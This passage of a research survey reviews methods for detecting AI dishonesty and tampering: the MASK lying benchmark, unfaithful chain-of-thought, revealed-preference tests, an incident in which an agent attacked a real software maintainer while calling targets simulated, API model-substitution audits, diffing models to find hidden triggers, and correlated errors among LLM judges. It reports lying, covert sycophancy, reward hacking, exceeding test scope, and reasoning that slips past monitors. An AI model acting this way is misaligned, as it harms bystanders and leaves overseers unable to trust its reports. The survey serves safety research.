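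Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before the collapse, using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when. This works, but it again requires an oracle.

Majority-vote training often improves accuracy, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each training step combines many questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong labels on unrelated questions push the model in different directions and largely cancel out, while correct labels push it in a common direction. Flipping up to 30% of correct labels at random left the direction of training intact, but flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length destroyed it. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect the method to fail on widely held misconceptions, and on questions that training repeats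 until their errors accumulate.

Rewarding a model for answering paraphrases of a question consistently can also improve accuracy. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), this raised the share of correct answers on a trivia benchmark from 42.0% to 51.5%, although some answers became consistent but wrong.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether consistency training also removes bad behaviour. They deliberately gave open models one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training.

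| Fault | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Broad harmful behaviour learned from narrow examples, such as risky financial advice | 72% |
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% |
| Relying on a misleading cue in the training data | 50% |
| Sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem | 25% |

Consistency training usually made sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani think this happened because sycophancy is a stable habit. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while attempts to exploit the scoring varied widely. The increase occurred mainly in base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. In models that had been trained this way, sycophancy stayed almost unchanged on average.

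They did not test models that deceive their developers on purpose. They expect such deception to be coherent and goal-directed, so by their reasoning consistency training would strengthen it.

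## Experiments on language models: comparing what they say with what they believe or do

A language model that gives the same false answer in every session may be mistaken. It is lying only if it believes something else. Researchers look for that belief by asking about the same fact in two situations, one where a false answer would help the model with its task and one where it has no incentive to mislead. If the model answers differently without the incentive, ignorance is a poor explanation for the false answer. Other experiments use the same design to compare what a model says with what it does.

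### How MASK tests for lies

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a set of 1,500 test cases. Many earlier tests of honesty had measured knowledge, because they counted a model as honest when its answers were correct. MASK separates honesty, which is agreement between what a model states and what it believes, from accuracy, which is agreement between what it believes and the facts. A model that sincerely repeats a myth is therefore honest but inaccurate.

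Each case concerns one proposition. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the page that hosts the benchmark's leaderboard, gives the example of whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The test has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt, written by a person, that creates a reason to say something false. For example, the model might have to write publicity for a zoo that advertises mammoths.
2. Separately, ask the plain question three times with no such pressure.
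3. Check that the belief is stable. The three answers must match, and for a yes-or-no proposition they must also fit the answers to two related questions, such as whether mammoths are extinct. If they don't, the model has "no belief" on the matter, and MASK does not count it as lying.
4. Compare the belief with the statement made under pressure. A second language model works out which position each answer takes, and a short program checks whether the positions match. A mismatch counts as a lie, and a refusal to take a position counts as evasion.

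The researchers labelled 150 cases by hand to check the comparator, and their verdicts agreed with the automated ones in 86.4% of cases.

In 27% of the private cases, which Scale Labs uses for its leaderboard, the prompt gives the model the relevant facts and then encourages it to tell a user something else. MASK includes no neutral questions for those cases, on the assumption that the model believes what it has just read.

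Lying also requires an intention to mislead, which MASK does not test for. Ren and colleagues instead chose situations where a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, such as a press statement or a grant proposal, and left out obvious fiction. Scale Labs puts the share of prompts that openly ask for a false position at 15% to 25% in most categories and about half in the disinformation category. A model that complies with these prompts may be following an instruction rather than deceiving on its own initiative, although what it writes would mislead readers either way.

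### Lying rates and model size

Ren and colleagues tested about 30 models. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Lied | Honest | Evasive or no belief | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 20.8% | 25.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

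These rates come from one attempt at each case. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once in 63.0% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 42.1%.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, so cases where a model has no belief count in its favor. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model in the test, looks honest mainly because it seldom has a stable belief to contradict. Leaving out the no-belief cases weakens the negative correlation, which disappears if a case also counts as a lie when the model lies at least once in ten attempts. The data show that larger models were no more honest than smaller ones, but are weaker evidence that size makes models lie.

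Scores have risen much since then. The highest on Scale Labs' leaderboard is 96.28, which means the model lied in fewer than 4% of cases. An earlier version of the page, Scale AI's *MASK*, already had a top score of 96.13 on 19 September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.33 with extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.27 without it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 49.07.

Some of this rise may not reflect greater honesty. Evasive answers and missing beliefs still raise the score, and they make up about 25% to 35% of responses across models. The prompt writers tested their prompts on seven older models and looked for prompts that worked, so the set may be harder for those models than for later ones. A model that recognises the test may also behave better in it than elsewhere.

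### Whether a neutral answer is a belief

A sceptic can object that the neutral answer is only another output. On this view, the model has no beliefs and just tends to produce different words after different prompts, so calling one answer its "belief" is arbitrary.

Ren and colleagues respond by defining a belief, for their purposes, as an answer that a model gives without pressure and keeps to across related questions. When a model contradicts itself on neutral questions, they put the case in a no-belief class and do not count it as lying. Larger models gave consistent answers more often, which fits the idea that there is something stable to measure.

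The check removes most guessing, though some can get through. Suppose a model says "yes" to a question 80% of the time, whatever the circumstances. Its three neutral answers will match about 52% of the time, and in about 21% of those cases its answer under pressure will differ from them by chance alone. The two related questions should catch many of these cases. Asking the plain question a fourth time, and treating that answer as if it came from the pressure prompt, would show how many remain.

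Like the consistency probes, MASK can't expose a falsehood that the model tells in every setting. If a developer has trained a model to deny some fact, MASK will record the denial as an honest belief.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o about the answers it had given under pressure, using follow-up questions designed to take it out of its assigned role. Its accounts agreed with MASK on 83.6% of the answers that MASK had classed as clearly honest or clearly lies. These accounts come from the same model, so they can't establish what it believes. But if the mismatches had been mostly noise, there would be no reason to expect GPT-4o to disown the same answers that MASK had flagged.

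### A lie detector that asked unrelated questions

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi et al., 2023) describes an earlier method for detecting lies without a second answer about the disputed fact. After a suspected lie, the investigator continues the same conversation by asking the model a fixed list of yes-or-no questions on unrelated subjects. A simple statistical classifier then estimates from the answers whether the model has just lied. The classifier is trained on answers that followed known lies and known honest statements.

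Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the classifier on GPT-3.5 instructed to lie about facts. It also worked on other models, on models trained to lie, on flattering falsehoods and on lies in a sales conversation. They concluded that lying left a recognisable pattern in a model's next responses.

Later work gave reasons to doubt that such detectors work on all kinds of lies. *Liars' Bench*, from 2025, tested three lie-detection techniques on more than 72,000 lies and honest answers from four models. The techniques consistently missed certain kinds of lies, especially those that couldn't be identified from the transcript alone. A classifier trained on lies that models were instructed to tell may partly detect the effects of the instruction. A model that lies for another reason, or that has learned a false claim as part of its ordinary behaviour, might answer the follow-up questions just as an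 honest model would.

### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is what an agent says it would choose, and a revealed preference is what it chooses when it has to act. Economists have long known that people's stated and revealed preferences differ. For example, someone may say they prefer healthy food and then buy crisps.

A model's stated preferences partly predict its behavior. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that put more value on the honest outcomes lied less on MASK, with a correlation of about −0.5.

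Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, looked for cases where a model's choices don't match the principles it endorses. They wrote 23 questions about general principles, each in ten wordings, and then presented concrete choices meant to test the same principles. If a model endorses a principle 90% of the time in general but follows it in only 50% of the concrete choices, the difference is 0.4. The average difference was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 completely reversed its preference.

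Not all of these differences are contradictions. One general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching choice, the model played Peter and picked between a woman with a higher income and a more attractive one. An opinion about what most people do doesn't commit Peter to either woman. Another question was whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. The matching test allowed only "she" or "he" for a nurse, which left no neutral option.

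### How the permitted answers change the gap

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the gap between models' stated values and their choices depends on the answers that researchers allow. It tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. Each model compared the values in pairs to produce a stated ranking, and its choices between actions in 3,000 dilemmas produced a second ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and zero means they are unrelated.

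| Comparing values in the abstract | Choosing in dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick one | Must pick one | Varies widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "depends" or "equal preference" | Must pick one | Generally higher, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "depends" or "equal preference" | May answer "depends" or "equal preference" | Near zero or negative for many models |

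When a model has no view on whether privacy matters more than respect, a forced choice adds an arbitrary result to its stated ranking. Letting it decline leaves only the comparisons where it has a firm view, and these match its choices in the dilemmas better. But when models could decline in the dilemmas too, many did so most of the time. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so the correlation was then calculated from the few choices that remained. A low figure in the last row of the table is therefore poor evidence that a model acts against its values.

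The models were the same throughout, so an investigator could have reported a large or small gap by changing which answers the models were allowed to give. A gap that appears only under forced choice may mean that the model is undecided and gives different answers each time it is asked.

The researchers also showed each model its own stated ranking before the dilemmas, to try to make its choices fit that ranking better. This rarely improved the fit and often made it worse.

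### Making models do what they chose

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that Gu and colleagues did not measure revealed preferences. A model that says what it would do about a runaway trolley is still stating a preference rather than acting on one, because no trolley exists and the model has no reason to think one does. The dilemmas in *Mind the Gap* have the same weakness.

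Wang and colleagues therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting either 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius, and others were creative, such as inventing funny meanings for acronyms. At equal output lengths, models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, so a preference for writing less would not explain the difference. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

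In another experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer. Models strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would probably be unwelcome. The study estimates that they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. The researchers call this covert sycophancy. A test that examines only the models' answers would miss it, because a model that avoids these questions doesn't have to flatter anyone.

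In the experiment on questions, six of the 20 models strongly tended to pick an option because of its position rather than the task. The researchers randomised the order of the options and corrected for this tendency when they estimated preferences. Otherwise, a model's preference could have appeared to reverse whenever the two options swapped places.

*AI Revealed Preferences* has no matching set of stated preferences, so it can't measure the gap between the two. It mentions a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues that compared both and found only moderate coherence. The stakes in *AI Revealed Preferences* were also mild, and nobody knows whether converting 80 temperatures is bad for a model in any way.

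### Written reasoning that omits its causes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers another view of the decision. Researchers can test whether the reasoning includes what actually changed the answer by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch and should appear in the reasoning.

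In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported such tests in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models in environments where a scoring flaw let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

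Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar problem without adding hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models answered "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments must have defended an answer the model reached for some other reason. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to well under 1% for the best reasoning models of the time.

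A model can easily use a hint without writing about it. Emmons and colleagues argued later that year that models find it much harder to hide their reasoning when a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. An investigator can therefore put more trust in written reasoning when the model needs it to reach the result. An omission alone is also weak evidence of concealment, since the model may have no access to what influenced it. People often misreport the causes of their own choices too.

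### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says it ran such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts, according to a passage from the institute's technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the company's Mythos 5 model did so in nine of 43 runs.

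In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The attempt failed and, as far as the institute knows, caused no harm. During the attack, the model described the people it targeted as simulated.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They started from a summary of the model's work up to just before the attack, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They used each edited summary in two ways. In some sessions, they let the model continue its task, with a simulator inventing the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked the model directly whether the attack was within the scope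 of the test and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the other six models in this experiment also attacked often in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's later model Opus 5.5. As in the studies of preferences, the result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the seven models showed a clear gap.

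A wider test used 100 simulated scenarios and eight models. Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or fewer. Anthropic's newer models tried this much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment. The researchers therefore could not tell how much the models' values had improved.

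The investigation also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument like this one, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that would allow the task to continue.

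Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. It weakens any safeguard that compares a model's actions with its written reasoning. If the model writes that the target is simulated, the attack looks acceptable and is consistent with that reasoning. The researchers report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident at the company for this reason.

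### From a gap to an intention

The replays show that Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked about it, but not that it had recognised the harm while attacking. The direct question drew attention to the issue, whereas models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the other runs, the model may never have considered the harm.

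MASK is less open to this objection. A model that has learned that mammoths are extinct can still draw on that fact when it writes the zoo's publicity. Mythos 5, by contrast, had to infer the maintainer's status from scattered evidence, and the question itself may have prompted it to do so.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training in good conduct carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, and that its reasoning favoured conclusions that let it finish the task. They call their evidence relatively indirect, because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. Neither explanation requires a plan to deceive anyone. A model that sincerely believed its target was simulated would not have been knowingly harming a person, even if it had poor reasons for that belief, and in the replays the target was simulated.

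If a model says that an attack would be wrong and then carries it out, its answers are a poor guide to its conduct, whether the cause is deceit, inattention or bad reasoning. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model can therefore act on the mismatch without first establishing intent. A developer who had relied on Mythos 5's answers to direct questions would have judged it safer than it was.

The invalid arguments all favoured the same conclusion, which is the best evidence of something more than carelessness. But this pattern fits self-deception as well as deliberate lying. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know what the model had concluded before it wrote its justification, and the written reasoning is not a reliable record of that.

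## Comparing two copies of a model to find substitution or hidden training

A model that gives the same false answer in every setting passes all the tests in the last two sections. But if later training taught it the falsehood, a copy saved before that training may still give the true answer. Comparing two copies can also show whether a company that sells access to a model is really running that model.

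### Testing whether two sets of answers share a source

Most people use large models through an API, a service that takes prompts over the internet and returns text. Customers can't see what produced the text. A provider can save money by running a smaller model than it advertises, or by compressing the advertised one (storing its weights less precisely). If the developer has published the weights, a customer can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the service's.

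One pair of answers reveals little, because models choose words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole collections of answers:

1. Choose 25 prompts. Theirs asked the model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia in one of five languages.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the service and ten from the trusted copy. Each answer is up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words) long.
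3. Measure the distance between the two collections using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), with answers counting as similar if they have the same tokens in the same positions.
4. Find out how large a distance chance alone would produce. One way is to shuffle all the answers together, split them at random into two new collections, and measure again, many times over. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the sources differ.

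The last step limits false alarms to about 5%. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Median power was 77.4% against compressed models and models with a hidden watermark in their text, but it was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

The test could also detect fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. After a single pass through 1,000 examples, it detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Training on one subject had therefore changed the model's answers on another.

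In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by a particular company. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. This doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model, because its answers seemed less varied than they should have been, and a different randomness setting could also cause that. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and reports that no company learned of the results before publication.

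### Providers that try to pass the test

A dishonest provider might notice a customer sending the same prompt repeatedly and answer those requests with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt only once. For each of 100 prompts from real users, they collect one answer from the service and 100 from the trusted copy. They then rank the answers to each prompt by how unlikely their words are under the trusted copy. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so about ten of its 100 answers should fall in the least likely tenth. If 30 do, the service is probably running something else.

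Zhu and colleagues also considered providers that substitute another model on only some requests. The table shows each test's power, averaged over every share of substituted requests from none to all. A test that couldn't distinguish the models would score about 5%, the permitted false-alarm rate.

| What replaced the genuine model | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma compressed to 4 bits | 39% | 21% |
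| Llama compressed to 4 bits | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral compressed to 4 bits | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma compressed to 8 bits | 5% | 4% |
| Llama compressed to 8 bits | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral compressed to 8 bits | 5% | 9% |
| A model with hidden instructions to ignore its safety rules | 86–90% | 75–82% |

Both tests mostly missed the milder compression. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell a model's text from its 8-bit copy's, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either, because models rarely identify their own size correctly and a provider can add a hidden instruction telling the model to give another name. Cai and colleagues suggest hardware that certifies which software it is running, but this works only if providers install it.

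### Innocent differences

Two untampered copies of a model can give different answers because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition rounds back to 100, but if it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 101. A model does vast numbers of such additions, and their order can depend on the processor and on how many other customers are using the service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies this changing load as the most common source of numerical noise.

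A tiny numerical difference can change the rest of a model's answer. In an example from *BlockLock* (2026), the score for one candidate token fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which put a different token first and made the rest of the answer diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that 32-bit arithmetic largely prevents such problems, but it is slower and uses more memory.

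A good test has to tolerate this noise. When Zhu and colleagues ran the genuine models on a different type of processor, neither test flagged them more than occasionally. A trivial formatting difference caused more trouble. One provider left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. The MMD test flagged that provider every time, but only 21% of the time after Zhu and colleagues restored the space.

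Whether compressing a model is deceptive depends on what the provider has promised. In Gao and colleagues' audit, only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect a model's answers. Providers also choose how random the answers are, whether to discourage repetition and what standing instructions to add, and they usually don't document these choices.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026) adjusted the older tests to accept a range of such settings. The adjusted tests had no power to detect a provider that substituted another model on 10% of 200 requests. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together, while occasional substitution produces a few answers that the claimed model would hardly ever write. The paper's own test therefore corrects for the shared shift and counts the unlikely answers that remain.

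This test raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, relying mainly on the providers' own descriptions. It had at least a 69% chance of detecting 10% substitution in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, but in one combination it almost never detected an older release substituted for its successor. It also usually flagged a provider that openly added its own instructions.

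For models whose weights are secret, the developer's official service can serve as the trusted copy. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers of such models that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They examined 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a service's answers to chosen prompts with those of known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's service, but about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues note that a gap like this does not by itself establish the cause. They treat an endpoint as a likely substitution only when its fingerprint matches a different model.

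### Subtracting one model's activations from another's

Someone who has the weights of both copies can also look inside them. As a model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. An investigator can run the base model and the altered copy on the same text and calculate

δ = average of (altered copy's activations − base model's activations)

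Whatever the two models do in the same way cancels out, so the remainder should reflect the later training.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, calculated δ, the difference between the two copies' activations, from the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the training. To interpret δ, they used the model to translate it into the words it most resembled. They also added an enlarged δ to the altered copy's activations while it was writing, which exaggerated what it had learned. For example, one model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and with δ added, its joke about a barista and a quantum physicist included "cozy cat coffee".

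The researchers tested 33 models trained on narrow material, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. They gave the results to a GPT-5 agent, which could also send five prompts to both copies. The agent identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the copies did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Identifying the details was harder. The first agent scored at least four out of five for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

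### Whether the test models are too easy

Minder and colleagues warn that these results may not carry over to ordinary training. Every example in a narrow training set has the same theme, so a model can improve its predictions by always representing that theme. The theme then affects its activations even on unrelated text.

Adding one ordinary text for every ten training examples made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above two out of five, the score for finding only the general topic. The ordinary text also sometimes made the false facts harder to teach. The researchers found little or no trace after broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant. A developer who hid an unwanted behaviour among ordinary training data would dilute the trace in the same way, even without intending to.

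*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the two models give to every possible next token. At 30 positions in each of 1,000 ordinary texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most, then finds the tokens that appear most often across these lists. It found more relevant words than subtracting activations did, even when the training examples were diluted with twice as much ordinary text.

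They also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted biases that had also been trained to conceal them. One bias was adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The top words included "chocolate" and pointed to at least a third of the biases. But Kocher and colleagues had the list of biases when they matched the words to them. An auditor without the list who saw only "chocolate" would still have to work out what the model did with it.

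How researchers build a test model can also affect how easily an auditor exposes it by asking questions. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditors had more success with models that more often stated their planted bias (a correlation of 0.79).

### A dictionary shared by both models

A single δ blends everything that changed. A crosscoder tries to separate the changes by learning a dictionary of features from both models' activations at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. For any text, the crosscoder picks a few features and uses them to reconstruct the activations of both models. Each feature has a separate list of numbers for each model, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares the sizes of the two lists:

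R = size for base / (size for base + size for altered copy)

A feature that matters equally to both models has an R of 0.5. If its size is 0.1 in the original model and 1.9 in the model trained further, R is 0.05, which suggests that the later training introduced the feature.

Many features that look new are already in the base model. Training a standard crosscoder favours small numbers, so it can shrink a feature's list for the base model to zero even though the base model uses the concept weakly. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that problems of this kind affected most of the features that seemed to exist only in a chat model. A later design reserves some features for one model, but *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that many of those are also shared concepts. An investigator therefore has to check whether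 the base model really lacks a feature before attributing that feature to the later training.

### Behaviour with a rare trigger

Hidden training may affect a model only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a code phrase. Suppose the behaviour appears on one prompt in a million. The probability that 10,000 random prompts all miss it is

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

or about 99%. An auditor would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour once. Meanwhile, a service that answers 100 million prompts a day would show it to about 100 users daily.

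Hitting the trigger once might not be enough to raise an alarm, because Mei and colleagues' test allows between five and eight odd answers in 200. The chance of hitting it could also be lower than one in a million, since a deceiver can choose a phrase that ordinary users would never type.

Looking at the weights avoids part of this problem, because the weights must contain the behaviour whether or not anyone uses the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built five small models with hidden behaviours, such as bringing up whales after a code phrase. They also trained a version of each to behave normally on prompts without the trigger. The best method translated the difference between the two copies' weights into words, and its top ten words included one for the hidden behaviour in 11 of 12 tests. Methods that compared activations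 or output scores often failed on the versions that left no trace on ordinary text.

No method withstood every attempt at evasion. The researchers also knew what word to look for, but a real auditor would not. As a control, they trained other copies on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Some apparent signs of hidden behaviour also appeared in these harmless copies. A difference between two copies can therefore show that one has had further training without showing that the training was malicious.

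### The need for a trusted copy

All of these methods need a trusted reference copy, much as Wheeler's test needs a trusted compiler. If the base model already has the hidden behaviour, subtracting one model from the other removes the evidence along with everything else they share.

An auditor who doesn't trust the base model can sometimes use an older copy. Minder and colleagues compared some of their altered chat models with versions from before the chat training, and the agent identified the planted false facts about as well as in the earlier comparison. But this method can't reveal anything that training introduced before the oldest available copy was saved. If a developer includes a hidden behaviour from the start of training, there may be no clean copy to compare with.

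## Experiments with several models or several sensors as checks

An auditor who has no trusted copy of a model can get a second view from a different model. Developers already do this on a large scale, using one language model to grade another's answers, filter its training data, supply its training rewards or monitor it in use. If they don't trust a single judge, they can take a majority vote among several.

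The usual argument for such panels is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the panel grows. Language models learn from similar text by similar methods, which is a reason to doubt that they err independently. Two studies in 2025 measured how much their errors overlap.

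### Counting shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, the average pair matched 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

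When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they had neither in common. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

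Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, they would both be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓), so they would agree on 65.3%. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. If the models actually agree on 75%, κ is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. The full measure, CAPA, also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

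Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, which is evidence against the explanation that accurate models are more similar because they have only the hardest questions left to get wrong. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute to the rise, because two models that both answered a wrongly keyed question correctly would appear to share an error.

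Shared errors distort grading because a judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. All nine judges in the study favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, so stopping a model from grading its own work does not remove the bias.

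### How nine judges provide two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

An effective number of votes expresses how much independent information a panel provides. Averaging k independent votes reduces the random variation (the variance) to 1/k of a single vote's. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the variance falls only to (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The effective number is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance:

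n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The first five judges already provided 1.96 effective votes.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected if they were independent. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when any judge dissented.

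Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel still provided only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a benchmark with fixed right answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem either, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

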